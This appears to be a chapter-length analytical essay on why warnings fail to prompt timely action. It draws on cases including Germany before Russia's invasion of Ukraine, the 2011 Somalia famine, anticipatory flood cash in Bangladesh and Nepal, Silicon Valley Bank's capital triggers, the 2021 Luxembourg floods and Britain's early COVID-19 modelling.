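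### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

In late 2021 the American and British governments began warning that Russia was preparing a large attack on Ukraine, and made some of their intelligence public. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. According to Ikani, the American warnings described in great detail what later happened, and the Biden administration fully accepted them. The French and German governments did not fully accept them. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, Bruno Kahl, was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

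Ikani attributes much of the doubt to earlier American mistakes. American intelligence had been wrong about Iraq two decades before, and the fall of Kabul to the Taliban had surprised Washington only months before. A French insider said people considered American intelligence "prone to political manipulation".

The German government could have heard the same warning from German experts. For *Caught off guard?*, Michaels (2024) collected 325 publications and media contributions about Russia and Ukraine by researchers at four German institutes and by four academics, dated between 1 November 2021 and 23 February 2022. She then reconstructed the warnings in the relevant items and interviewed six experts and four policymakers.

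She judged the great majority of the warnings timely, accurate and convincing. As early as November, André Härtel of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs urged the West to take the threat of a large attack seriously and proposed preparing sanctions that would halt the new Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline. In February his colleague Margarete Klein compared several scenarios and warned that an invasion beyond the eastern Donbas region was likely and imminent. Most warnings contained credible evidence, a clear judgment of probability and harm, and advice on what Germany should do or an explanation of why the issue mattered politically. But policymakers showed little interest in discussing the scenario, according to experts they had consulted.

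Michaels's interviews suggest several reasons. One policymaker had been skeptical of the disclosed American and British intelligence because its sources were unknown. Others believed that an open invasion would be too damaging to Russia. Israeli analysts had reasoned similarly about Egypt before 1973. Germany's own intelligence service also warned later and less confidently than its allies did.

Distrust can make a warning much less persuasive. Suppose a German official starts with a 10 per cent chance of an invasion. If she thinks American agencies are nine times as likely to give such a warning when an invasion is coming as when it isn't, the warning raises her estimate to 50 per cent. If, because of Iraq, she thinks they are only twice as likely to do so, it rises to 18 per cent. Her doubts could then justify delaying an expensive step such as stopping the pipeline, but not failing to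 plan for an invasion, which costs little and is still worthwhile at 18 per cent.

Michaels's study is a limited test of the experts. She chose people with deep knowledge who had written a good deal and were prominent in the debate. This excluded academics who mostly commented orally, including a well-connected one who took a more conciliatory view of Russia. A minister who also listened to him would have heard more disagreement than her sample contains.

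The warnings were also less confident than a list of them suggests. In mid-December one of the institutes' analysts predicted that Russia would attack unless the West met its demands, but thought a large conventional invasion very unlikely. Most of the experts Michaels interviewed had warned of an attack, yet thought or hoped until the end that Russia would not attempt a large invasion because it would lose too much by it. Given the experts' own doubts, it is not surprising that ministers did not expect a large invasion either.

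The case counts against the idea that better wording is enough. The German warnings met nearly all of Michaels's criteria for a good warning but changed little. The case fits the other part of the persuasion theory better, since American officials accepted their own agencies' warnings while many Germans doubted them. Michaels also notes that outside experts have closer links to government in the United States and Britain than in Germany.

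### Words and numbers

A warning can also fail because the warner and the reader understand the same words differently. Collins (2018), in *How likely is "likely"?*, quotes the best-known example. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates wrote of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia within the year. Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, took this to mean a chance of about 65 per cent. Members of the board that produced such estimates gave him figures ranging from 20 to 80 per cent.

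Even the people responsible for the sentence disagreed about what it meant. How much this matters depends on what the precaution costs. If it costs 1 million and would avert a loss of 50 million, it is worth taking whether a reader understands the warning to mean a 20 per cent or an 80 per cent chance of that loss. If it costs 20 million, it is worth taking only when the chance is above 40 per cent, so the first reader should refuse it and the second should take it. Vague words therefore do the most damage when leaders are considering expensive measures, such as mobilizing an army.

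Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, argued for consistent use of a few expressions of odds. In his example, an officer briefing others on aerial photographs first states a fact, that there is a new airfield at a certain place. He then gives a judgment, that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield. Finally he says that the other side could easily extend the runways and that "it is possible that they will", which tells the listener very little.

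Wark's later CIA survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions. According to an editor's note to Kent's essay, his efforts to put numbers on such judgments "did not prevail".

Numbers can also mislead, because readers may assume that a forecaster who writes "65 per cent" has better evidence than one who writes "probably". Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, recommends that warning analysts concentrate on possibilities more than on probabilities, so that they do not overlook an unlikely but serious threat. This is good advice for people looking for threats, but leaders need at least a rough idea of how likely a threat is to apply the cost-loss rule.

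### What users of epidemic forecasts asked for

Epidemic forecasts usually include numbers, so they show what happens when warners quantify the threat. Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, surveyed 143 people and interviewed 13 about forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic. Among those surveyed, 105 people across 46 countries reported taking part in policy discussions.

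Respondents most often received estimates of how much a measure would reduce the epidemic (65 per cent), of the epidemic's peak (64 per cent) and of how many people were infected (62 per cent). Few received the doubling time, although it determines how much the epidemic grows during a delay. They preferred graphs and short policy briefs more often than they received them, but received scientific papers more often than they preferred them. Forecasts were most useful for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to order more tests. One senior official in Iceland said that decision-makers wanted to know whether things would be "twice as bad, half as bad, or about the same".

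The researchers also asked what gave people confidence in a forecast. The table shows the share of respondents who chose each answer, by their country's income level.

| | High (25 people) | Upper-middle (12) | Lower-middle (35) | Low (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the modellers' earlier work | 76% | 75% | 63% | 62% |
| Seeing the uncertainty stated explicitly | 72% | 83% | 34% | 23% |
| Dealing directly with the modellers | 68% | 92% | 54% | 46% |

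At every income level, most respondents relied on what they knew of the modellers' earlier work, which fits the theory of Meyer and his co-authors. Stating uncertainty helped far more in richer countries. In poorer ones, interviewees gave more weight to the source's credibility and to contact with experts, and some described resistance to foreign models that outsiders had imposed without consulting them. A format that reassures a health ministry in a rich country may therefore do little in a poorer one.

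These percentages are rough. The 23 per cent in the last column represents three people. The researchers recruited largely through their own networks, which probably favoured people who already knew modellers. Respondents were recalling events from several years earlier, and few if any of them were politicians. The survey also measured what people valued in a forecast, and a minister can value a forecast without acting on it.

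In *How does policy modelling work in practice?*, Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 modellers, advisers and officials in 13 countries and jurisdictions. They found that links between modellers and governments varied widely. In Japan, modellers worked inside the health ministry during the first wave. In South Korea, where modelling expertise was limited, an influential infectious-disease specialist passed findings to the government. Interviewees in countries with similar arrangements reported similar experiences. The researchers did not try to explain why some countries controlled the disease better than others, so their results cannot show that closer links led to earlier action.

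### Blaming the messenger

One objection is that this view excuses the people who had the power to act. A Responsible Statecraft commentary (2020) from the first weeks of the pandemic predicted that inquiries would focus more on the warnings than on the response, and that people who wanted to blame the warners would say their predictions had not been precise enough. Almost any warning is open to this complaint, since no forecast gets every detail right.

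The theory can also become circular, because an investigator can call any failed warning unpersuasive and then cite that as the reason it failed. Testing the theory requires a measure of persuasiveness that does not depend on the outcome. Michaels's criteria come close to one, and the German warnings met them but still failed.

Meyer accepts part of the objection. He thinks some British scientists should have warned more forcefully in early 2020, but he also writes that the key explanation may ultimately be leaders who cannot deal with uncomfortable advice. He urges warners to recommend an action, but they may lose credibility if they propose something leaders consider politically impossible, or recommend too little if they propose only what leaders will accept.

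### Persuasive and wrong

False warnings can also persuade. In 2002 and early 2003 the American and British governments warned that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. Senior officials described a specific danger and proposed a response that several leaders already favoured. The warning persuaded many legislators and some allied governments, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. In 2022 the memory of this false warning made the accurate warning that Russia would invade Ukraine harder to believe.

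Ikani notes that analysts who want to persuade may simplify their findings and lose accuracy. Even if accuracy doesn't suffer, making warners more persuasive is useful only if the extra actions cost less than the losses they prevent. Suppose an office receives 585 warnings, of which 90 are true, and acts on a fifth of the true ones and a fifth of the false ones. Training its warners to be more persuasive then doubles both shares. The office takes 117 more actions and averts 18 more harms. If each harm would have cost 50 million, the training prevents 900 million in losses. The extra actions cost 117 million if each costs 1 million, but 2.34 billion if each costs 20 million.

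A warner who has to persuade the same people again has a further reason not to be fully frank. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* models an agency, such as the World Health Organization, that privately receives early information about repeated dangers. People respond to its warnings only if they think its information is accurate, so it has to weigh getting a good response now against protecting its reputation for the next event. In the model, this can lead a sensible agency to raise some false alarms and leave some real dangers unannounced, even though its information is good.

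## The view that the response must be agreed in advance

The explanations so far assume that somebody decides what to do after a warning arrives. Many people who work on famines and floods think that is too late. When an organization has no plan, a warning only starts an argument about who should act, what they should do and who should pay, and the argument uses up the lead time. They would rather have the argument beforehand and agree on what will trigger the response.

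This kind of delay can occur even when nobody is foolish or timid. Suppose five bodies must approve a response one after another, and each takes two weeks. The response then starts ten weeks after the warning. If the lead time is eight weeks, even a good warning fails.

An agreed trigger also protects the person who acts. The manager in the earlier example, who feared for her promotion, had a much higher cut-off than her organization. If the board had agreed months before to close the plant at a certain reading, a needless shutdown would be the board's mistake and not hers.

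This view fits parts of some earlier cases. In the summer of 2001, the American agencies that worked abroad had a plan for responding to terrorist threats and used it, while the domestic agencies had none and did little. At the IMF, nobody was clearly responsible for following up on Rajan's speech.

### The famine in Somalia

The Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011) traces the warnings to August 2010, when the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the American government funds, forecast poor rains because of La Niña, a periodic cooling of the Pacific. Two rainy seasons then failed. According to FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012), the network and a UN-managed unit for Somalia issued warnings throughout the 11 months before the famine, including one in March 2011 that specifically warned of famine.

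The UN declared famine in parts of southern Somalia on 20 July 2011. Significant funding arrived only later that month, according to Circle of Blue, a news organization that covers water. Some donors had given smaller sums earlier. An evaluation by Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, records a grant of 3 million dollars in March and considers whether Australia should have made major commitments before the declaration. The famine killed about 258,000 people, half of them under five, according to a 2013 study cited in IPS's *Another Somalian Famine* (2017).

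In practice donors treated the declaration as their trigger, but it comes only after many people have died. The classification behind it requires acute malnutrition above 30 per cent, extreme food shortages in at least a fifth of households, and more than 2 deaths per 10,000 people per day. In a district of 500,000 people, that death rate means more than 100 deaths a day. FEWS NET (2012) reported that surveys in 2011 found malnutrition above the famine level in 11 of 16 places and death rates above it in five areas.

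Lack of agreement was not the only obstacle. Al-Shabaab, an armed Islamist group, controlled much of the south and had barred several aid agencies, and donors feared that their aid would reach it. A signed plan would not have given the agencies access. But *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, a report from the London think tank Chatham House, notes that the same drought caused a wider emergency in the Horn of Africa, where early warnings also went unheeded. It describes delay as typical of food emergencies there and in the Sahel over three decades, so Al-Shabaab cannot explain all of the delay.

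Oxfam and Save the Children's *A Dangerous Delay* (2012) urged governments and aid agencies to act on early warnings without waiting for certainty. Chatham House proposed a way to do this that donors might accept. Plans would start with "no regret" steps, which are worth taking even if the crisis never comes, and move on to more expensive ones as the evidence improved. Donors would tie later payments to triggers agreed beforehand. This approach is close to what the cost-loss rule recommends.

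### Cash before the flood

Aid agencies now call this approach anticipatory action. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) lists its three components: a trigger based on a forecast, an agreed plan of action, and money already set aside. The money is released when the forecast passes a preset level. In 2024 the World Food Programme (WFP) covered more than 6.2 million people in 44 countries in this way, according to Anticipation Hub's *WFP's updated evidence base on anticipatory action 2025*.

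Pople and her colleagues studied one of the first large attempts, along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in July 2020. It had two triggers. On 4 July, the ten-day forecast gave a better than even chance of a flow high enough to occur only about once in five years. WFP then began telephoning poor households to check their details, which would have cost little if no flood had come. On 11 July, the five-day forecast passed a water level of 20.35 metres, 0.85 metres above the government's danger level, which committed WFP to paying. More than half of the 23,434 households received their money on 14 July. Each household got 4,500 taka, about two weeks' spending on food, from a UN emergency fund. The river was forecast to peak at the gauge on 17 July, and flooding in most villages peaked some days later.

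In the severe floods of 2019, cash from the same fund reached people about 100 days after the peak. This contrast is the best evidence for the view that the response must be agreed in advance. In 2020, the people who controlled the money had approved its use before the forecast came, so no one had to persuade a minister or compete for attention. However, the comparison covers only two years, and pilot projects tend to get unusual care.

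To measure the effect on households, the researchers compared those WFP had selected for the cash with those its payment system happened to exclude. WFP paid through a single mobile-money company and left out households without an active account there, even if they were on the same lists and in the same villages. The researchers surveyed 6,803 selected households and 2,235 that WFP had left out. The second column below shows the average among households left out, and the third adds the estimated effect of the cash to that average.

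| | No cash | Cash before the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Took any step to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Had an adult who went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | 11% |
| Children ate three meals the day before the survey, about three months later | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10, about three months later | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The figures for going without food are the most striking but the weakest, because they rely on what about 1,400 households remembered of the flood five months later. By then the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared, although adults in households that got the cash were eating better. Households were not randomly assigned to get the cash, and those that did were slightly better educated. The study also can't separate the effect of the cash from the effect of a warning,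 since a family that suddenly receives money from WFP also learns that a bad flood is coming.

If the flood had not come, the money would still have gone to very poor people, 91 per cent of whom reported spending it on food or water. Such a false alarm wastes little, so a low trigger is easy to defend. This reasoning does not apply to triggers for closing a bank or mobilizing an army.

### Early cash against late cash

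The study in Bangladesh compared cash with no cash, whereas *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) compared early cash with the same amount paid later. It randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal during a flood in 2022 and 300 in Bangladesh during one in 2024. The late group received its money about six weeks after the flood peak in Nepal and one month after it in Bangladesh.

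A few weeks after the flood, before the late group was paid, the early group scored 2.4 per cent higher on a measure of diet and reported better mental health. After the late group was paid, the two groups were about equal and stayed so. Christian and colleagues consider this a clear gain, since the early group was better off at first and no worse off afterwards. In Nepal, however, the "anticipatory" payments began two days after the flood's peak, so that part of the trial is better evidence for paying quickly than for acting on a forecast.

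Humphrey and Kurtz (2026), in *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?*, reviewed this trial and others for the aid agency Mercy Corps. They suggest that the overall gain in Nepal and Bangladesh may be modest, because the groups converged so quickly. Early cash did more where a disaster threatened people's livelihoods. In north-east Nigeria, $400 paid before severe floods did not improve diets more than the same amount paid afterwards, but families used it to strengthen shelters and protect their belongings. In Mongolia, poorer herders who got cash before an extreme winter avoided large livestock losses.

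The size and form of the payment also mattered. In a randomized study in Somalia, some households received 210 dollars at once before a forecast drought and others received 70 dollars a month for three months. Both groups ate better, but only the single payment significantly reduced livestock losses. Perhaps 70 dollars does not buy enough fodder to save a herd. An agreed trigger can therefore release money on time but in a form that does not suit the intended action.

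The wider evidence mostly points the same way. Anticipation Hub reports on 16 WFP studies from 12 countries. Ten of them measured whether households had an acceptable diet, and eight of those found that more did. Some had weak comparison groups, and the studies did not systematically separate the effect of the cash from that of the accompanying warnings. *Cash, Crops and Climate* describes a randomized trial in Chad that began after drought triggers fired in April and May 2026 and tests whether adding seeds to the cash helps.

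### Measures that move too late

A trigger can prompt timely action only if the thing it measures changes early enough. In 1991 the United States adopted a rule called prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what the bank owns minus what it owes, under accounting rules. The rule was supposed to stop regulators from waiting too long and so limit losses to the fund that insures deposits.

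Congress's audit office (the Government Accountability Office, or GAO) and others have reported since the 1990s that capital can lag behind other signs of trouble. GAO concludes that the rule has not prevented widespread losses to the fund, as it was meant to do.

The capital trigger did not fire in time for Silicon Valley Bank. GAO found that this bank and Signature Bank, which failed two days later, both had strong capital measures in 2022. The simplified bank from earlier shows how that can happen. It has 10 million dollars in capital against 100 million in securities. A two-point rise in interest rates takes about 10 million off the market value of the securities, which wipes out the capital, leaving aside any gain from cheap deposits. But if the rules let the bank count the securities at the price it paid, it still reports capital of 10 per cent, and a trigger at 4 per cent does not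 fire until the bank has to sell. Silicon Valley Bank failed two days after it announced such a sale.

One remedy is to measure capital better. After the failure, the Federal Reserve planned to consider making more banks count gains and losses on securities in their capital, according to the news report *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*. GAO prefers to add other triggers, such as interest-rate risk, concentrated assets or poor management. In 2011 it recommended that regulators consider such triggers. They did but adopted none, and GAO has since asked Congress to consider requiring them.

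The regulators have some reason for their reluctance. A trigger set at Silicon Valley Bank's own long-term limit on interest-rate risk would have fired years before the bank failed, but presumably also at many banks that never failed. That would be acceptable if the trigger only required a bank to reduce the risk, but much harder to justify if it restricted the bank's business.

### Levels set too high

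In July 2021, floods in Luxembourg damaged more than 6,500 homes and cost insurers over 145 million euros. The forecasts had changed early, but this did not set off the official triggers. *Signals without action* (Da Costa, Ebert and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the days before the floods.

Forecasters run a weather model many times with slightly different starting conditions and estimate the chance of extreme rain from the share of runs that produce it. From 7 July, some runs showed very heavy rain over Luxembourg. An index comparing the runs with the model's usual climate passed 0.5, a moderate signal, by 9 July and reached 0.8, a very strong one, by 11 July. The flooding began on the night of 13 July.

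The national weather service had access to these forecasts, but its rules did not use them. Its warning levels depended on a single best forecast of rainfall at one station, Findel. A red warning required 80 millimetres in 24 hours or 45 in six. The forecast for Findel stayed below these thresholds, so the service issued a yellow warning on the morning of 13 July and an orange one the next morning. On 14 July Findel recorded 74.2 millimetres in 12 hours, the most it had measured in a day since observations began in 1947, but the service issued no red warning for rain. It did not count readings from a station about 12 kilometres away, which recorded 105.8 millimetres in 24 hours.

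The water agency issued a red flood alert at 17:20 UTC on 14 July, when several rivers were already flooding. The action due at red was an assessment, so even this alert was not a trigger in the strict sense. The Prime Minister then had to decide whether to call the national Crisis Unit, which first met at midnight.

Waiting for near-certainty can be expensive. Suppose a town can spend 1 million on barriers and evacuation against a flood that would cost 50 million. Starting four days ahead would prevent 20 million of that loss, while starting on the day would prevent 2.5 million. Four days ahead, the forecast gives a 20 per cent chance of a flood, and by the day itself this will have either risen to 90 per cent or fallen to zero. Acting early is worth 3 million on average (a fifth of 20 million, minus the 1 million spent), while waiting for 90 per cent is worth about 0.3 million. The early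 trigger is therefore worth about ten times as much, even though four in five of its alarms are false, compared with one in ten for the late trigger.

Da Costa writes in an article republished by the University of Reading that fixed levels do coordinate the response, make the chain of command clear and reduce needless disruption. An earlier alert is also not enough. According to Da Costa and colleagues, the neighbouring countries issued red alerts on 13 July, yet more than 180 people died in Germany, where over a third of the residents in one survey reported receiving no alert.

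The researchers worked from public records, so they could not know what officials thought or discussed privately. A study of one flood also cannot show how often the index reaches 0.8 and no flood follows. Luxembourg would need that figure to choose a better level.

### Measures that people can adjust

People who will lose out when a trigger takes effect have a reason to change the measure behind it. Silicon Valley Bank's managers responded to a breached limit by changing an assumption in the model. If regulators had built a trigger on the bank's own figures, the same change might have switched it off.

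In Bangladesh nobody could manipulate the trigger. A European forecasting system and the government's own flood centre produced the forecasts, and neither the donors nor the households could alter the river. Armies are in a much worse position, because the enemy controls what they measure. Egypt held large exercises near the Suez Canal in the years before 1973. If Israel had called up its reserves whenever those exercises reached a set size, Egypt could have exhausted the reservists with harmless manoeuvres, or built up its forces slowly and stayed below that size.

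The earlier a measure is available, the easier it often is to adjust. Deaths in a famine are hard to dispute but come last. A model can produce a figure months ahead, but that figure depends on assumptions that somebody has chosen.

The people who must act on a trigger often help to set it, and they can choose a level so high that they never have to act. AI developers, who write the triggers in their own safety rules, face the same temptation. Agreeing in advance does not remove the reluctance to act, and may only move it to the meeting where people choose the level. The reluctance should still be easier to resist there, since no one yet faces an actual crisis and the expense of responding to it.

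### Triggers with no resources attached

Even an early trigger achieves little if people lack the means to act. GDPC's *Reaching the Last Mile* (2026), a seminar summary from a disaster-preparedness centre, reports a survey of 378 households in a flood-prone part of Malawi after Cyclone Freddy in March 2023. Of these, 78.6 per cent had received a warning, but only 40 per cent took any early action and 30.7 per cent evacuated beforehand. The area had one evacuation centre for 63 square kilometres. Some families stayed at home because they feared they would have nothing to eat at the centre.

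Forecasters predicted the flood eight days ahead, but many households heard only the day before, after the message had passed from the national forecasters through district councils and then local committees. Some of these households had heard a warning of prolonged rain and did not expect a flood. Another study in the same series found that officials had told residents of a flat ward in Kenya to move to higher ground and to go to an evacuation centre that did not exist.

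Luxembourg was far richer, but part of its plan did not work either. A government phone app should have sent an alert on 14 July, but nobody received it because the app's security certificate had expired.

However, money alone does not get everyone to act on a warning. In Bangladesh in 2020, cash raised the share of households that took any step to prepare from 53 to only 59 per cent. Some of the others may have had nothing useful they could do, or nowhere to go.

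### Where judgement does better

A trigger works best when the same harm recurs often, a reliable measure changes before it happens, and the right action is known. River floods in Bangladesh meet all three conditions, but many other dangers do not.

In the Horn of Africa drought of 2021, Somali herders knew the forecasts, but many hesitated to sell their animals or move. According to Humphrey and Kurtz, selling early would have locked in a loss if the rains improved, and moving could have exposed families to violence. A rule that told everyone to sell at a given rainfall forecast would have ruined some of them. In Niger, where drought coincided with insecurity and crop pests, cash given before the drought improved people's diets but did not protect their livelihoods any better than later aid.

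People using their judgement can also take in evidence that nobody thought to put in the rule. A Luxembourg official who was free to decide could have considered the second rain station and the forecasts from abroad.

But people with this freedom often do not use it. American supervisors did not need a capital trigger to act against Silicon Valley Bank. GAO found that the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had identified numerous concerns at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as early as 2018 but had not taken enforcement action. GAO recommended clearer rules for escalating concerns, with measurable criteria. The Federal Reserve agreed but had not yet put them in place when GAO last reported.

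A trigger can combine the two by setting the latest point at which an agreed action must start while leaving officials free to act sooner. Anyone who wants to stop the action after the trigger fires would have to give written reasons. This would have helped in Somalia, where the warnings were early and nobody had to explain the delay. It would not have saved Silicon Valley Bank unless regulators had also changed the measure behind the trigger, because officials who rely on a trigger to know when to worry may assume there is no problem until it fires.

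### A test of triggers against judgement

The trials in Nepal, Bangladesh and Nigeria compared early payments with late ones. None of them compared a trigger with an official who had the same money and forecasts and decided for herself. If such an official would also have paid on 14 July, the early payment in Bangladesh depended on the money set aside and did not require the trigger.

A fair test would randomly split 200 flood-prone districts into two halves. In one half, a forecast above a set level would release the fund automatically. In the other, an official would decide when to release it. The researchers would count the losses and the payments in both halves, including payments made for floods that never came. If the trigger were set at a one-in-five-year flood, about 20 districts in each half would flood badly in an average year. Neighbouring districts flood together, so the test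 would need several years and more than one river. It should also let the recipients differ between the two halves. In the trial by Christian and colleagues, WFP chose the households in both groups before the flood, so the trial could not show how much aid goes to the wrong people when an agency acts on a forecast. WFP describes acting early as a trade-off between speed and precision.

Wars and bank failures are too rare for direct tests of agreed triggers. The best substitute is to apply a proposed trigger to old records and compare when it would have fired with when officials acted. Researchers could test GAO's proposed triggers this way on the records of every American bank. The records must include banks that survived, because otherwise the test would miss false alarms. Whoever sets the trigger levels should do so without looking at the failures used for the test.

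## January and February 2020: the epidemic models and the five explanations

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic is a good case for choosing between the five explanations because the scientists who advised the British government left minutes and emails dated before anyone knew how the epidemic would turn out. Hindsight bias can't have shaped what they wrote, although it may have shaped which messages people later chose to publish.

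### Estimating an epidemic from three travellers

On 31 December 2019 the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of several pneumonia cases of unknown cause in Wuhan, a Chinese city of 11 million people. Scientists soon identified a new coronavirus related to the one that causes SARS, a disease that had killed at least 774 people in 2002 and 2003. By 16 January 2020 officials in Wuhan had confirmed 41 cases. Thailand had found two more and Japan one, all in people who had travelled from Wuhan.

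In *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City* (Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues, 2020), published on 17 January, a team at Imperial College London used those three travellers to estimate how many cases Wuhan really had. Very few people fly abroad from Wuhan on any given day, so if three infected people had already done so, many more had probably stayed at home. The calculation has three steps:

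1. About 3,301 people a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served a population of 19 million. The chance that any one of them flew abroad on a given day was therefore 3,301/19,000,000, or about 1 in 5,800.
2. About ten days passed between a person's infection and the detection of the case, so the chance that an infected person flew abroad in that time was about ten times as high, or 1 in 576.
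3. If one case in 576 turns up abroad, three cases abroad imply about 3 × 576, or roughly 1,730 in total. The team's slightly different statistical method gave 1,723.

The 95 per cent interval was wide, from 427 to 4,471, because the estimate relied on only three cases found abroad. If Wuhan had had only 427 cases, on average fewer than one would have turned up abroad. The official count of 41 was much less plausible, because the chance of finding three or more cases abroad would then have been less than one in 10,000, assuming that infected people travelled as often as everyone else and independently of one another.

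The estimate remained well above the official count under different assumptions. If the airport served only the city's 11 million people, the estimate fell to 996. With only two cases abroad it was 1,149, and the lower end of that interval, 190, was still more than four times the official total. The estimate covered only people ill enough to need hospital care, so it left out mild infections.

The weakest assumption was that the travellers had been infected independently. On 26 January, Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, asked Neil Ferguson of the Imperial team whether the estimate could be wrong because, for example, the travellers had all caught the virus from one security guard at the airport. In his reply, headed *Re: current situation CONFIDENTIAL* (2020), Ferguson listed three corrections his team was considering. Two would raise the estimate, and he did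 not yet know what effect the third would have.

Imai and colleagues at Imperial had already updated their estimate on 22 January, after the number of cases found abroad rose from three to seven. They now estimated 4,000 cases in Wuhan (1,000 to 9,700), while China had confirmed 440. They warned against concluding that the outbreak had doubled within a week, since reporting delays could explain the change, and said they could not yet estimate how fast it was growing.

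A team in Hong Kong did estimate the growth, in *Nowcasting and forecasting the potential domestic and international spread* (Wu, Leung and Leung, 2020), which The Lancet published on 31 January. They estimated that 75,815 people in greater Wuhan had been infected by 25 January (37,304 to 130,330). This is far above Imperial's figure, partly because it includes mild infections and is for a week later. They also estimated that each infected person was infecting about 2.7 others and that the epidemic was doubling every 6.4 days. They warned that large cities abroad could have outbreaks of their own, and urged governments to have plans ready for quick use.

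The Imperial reports estimated the current state of the outbreak in Wuhan and recommended wider testing in China, but neither contained a forecast for Britain. The Lancet paper contained a forecast and a recommendation, but both were for the whole world.

### When the danger became recognizable

Qingyuan Zhao, a Cambridge statistician from Wuhan, argues in *Small Data, Big Time* (2021) that the evidence available by 10 January was enough to conclude that the virus was very likely highly infectious. Commercial laboratories had identified a SARS-like coronavirus in December, and one hospital had filled all 16 intensive-care beds it reserved for pneumonia patients. Zhao admits that some hindsight bias is perhaps unavoidable in such an account.

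Hardly anyone outside China could have seen that evidence. The National Health Commission had asked laboratories outside the national disease-control centre to destroy their samples and keep their results to themselves. One booklet from Wuhan's health commission defined a suspected case as one with a direct link to a particular seafood market, so doctors who followed it could not discover that the virus was spreading elsewhere. Reporting a case through the surveillance system at first required a consultation inside the hospital, but within a week it required the provincial health commission's approval. Wuhan's official count stayed at 41 from 11 to 16 January, largely because the city did not receive approved test kits until 16 January.

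On 13 January British advisers rated the risk to the UK as very low, and the Chinese information they had studied gave them little reason to rate it higher. The Imperial estimate was valuable because it relied on cases that Thailand and Japan had found, which nobody in Wuhan could withhold.

After 17 January the main uncertainty was how deadly the virus was. Woolhouse addressed this in an email headed *current situation CONFIDENTIAL* (2020), which he sent on 25 January to Ferguson and to Jeremy Farrar, who ran the medical research charity Wellcome. The WHO had just published central estimates that each infected person infected two others and that 4 per cent of cases died. Taking these numbers at face value, Woolhouse calculated that almost half the British population would catch the virus within about a year, deaths would at least double, and the health system would be overwhelmed. He wrote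 that his undergraduates could have done the calculation on a pocket calculator.

If half of Britain's 67 million people were infected and 4 per cent of them died, there would be about 1.3 million deaths. Woolhouse hoped that this fatality rate was about ten times too high. Imperial's estimate gave him reason to hope, because if China was confirming only one serious case in nine but counting most of the deaths, the true rate would be below half a per cent. But confirmed cases were doubling every two days, and people who would later die still counted as survivors. By that afternoon he feared that the rate was 8 per cent. The same data were compatible with about 130,000 British deaths or with 2.7 million.

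This wide range is the best evidence that the warning was unclear. Whether the warning justified an action depends on what the action cost and how many deaths it would avert. Suppose the government valued preventing one death at 1 million pounds, and could spend 500 million on tests, protective equipment and plans that would avert a twentieth of the deaths. Under the cost-loss rule, with 130,000 deaths at stake, these preparations would be worthwhile above a probability of about 8 per cent. A lockdown that cost 100 billion and averted half of the deaths would not be worthwhile at any probability. With 1.3 million deaths at stake, the preparations would be worthwhile above a probability of under 1 per cent, and the lockdown above about 15 per cent. An official who was as unsure as Woolhouse should therefore have started preparing at once, but could reasonably have waited before closing anything.

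The scientists closest to the data thought the chance of an epidemic outside China was far higher than 8 per cent. On 21 January Woolhouse asked Farrar whether the virus would go global. Farrar replied in an email headed *Re: novel coronavirus* (2020) that it would and probably already had, and called it a "sort of worst hybrid of flu+SARS". On 25 January Ferguson told Woolhouse that he fully agreed, and that he and Farrar had said the same the previous evening to Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England.

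Those emails may be unrepresentative, because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published them after the disaster. The minutes of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the government in a crisis, are stronger evidence. They show that on 28 January, 17 scientists, including Vallance and Whitty, estimated that each infected person infected two to three others and that the epidemic was doubling every three to four days, so the warning was recognizable by then at the latest.

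When early modellers misjudged how fast the epidemic was growing, they mostly underestimated it. On 25 January Ferguson thought the epidemic was doubling every six to eight days. An epidemic that doubles every 6.4 days grows about 21-fold in four weeks, while one that doubles every 3.5 days grows 256-fold. Zhao reanalysed some of the published models and found that they had greatly underestimated the growth, which a simple plot of the data would have revealed.

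### What the British government did with it

SAGE held its first meeting on the virus on 22 January. According to *Precautionary SAGE 1 minutes* (2020), there were almost certainly many more cases than China had reported, and each infected person very probably infected more than one other. But the data were so uncertain that "a reasonable worst case cannot be made reliably". A reasonable worst case is the most severe plausible scenario, which British officials use for planning. Uncertainty is an odd reason not to have one, since planners need a worst case most when they are unsure. In SAGE's defence, the WHO estimates that Woolhouse used came out the day after the meeting.

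The health department already had three conditions for escalating the response: infections among health workers, sustained spread between people, and spread unconnected to Wuhan. SAGE found that the first had been met, the second probably had, and the third had not yet. Its members agreed that the government should "review its response" if the virus spread from person to person outside China, or if Britain had a severe case. Neither condition was a full trigger, because a review isn't an agreed action. The members also saw no practical preventive steps before Chinese New Year, which was three days away, and advised against screening travellers at ports because temperature checks miss many infected people.

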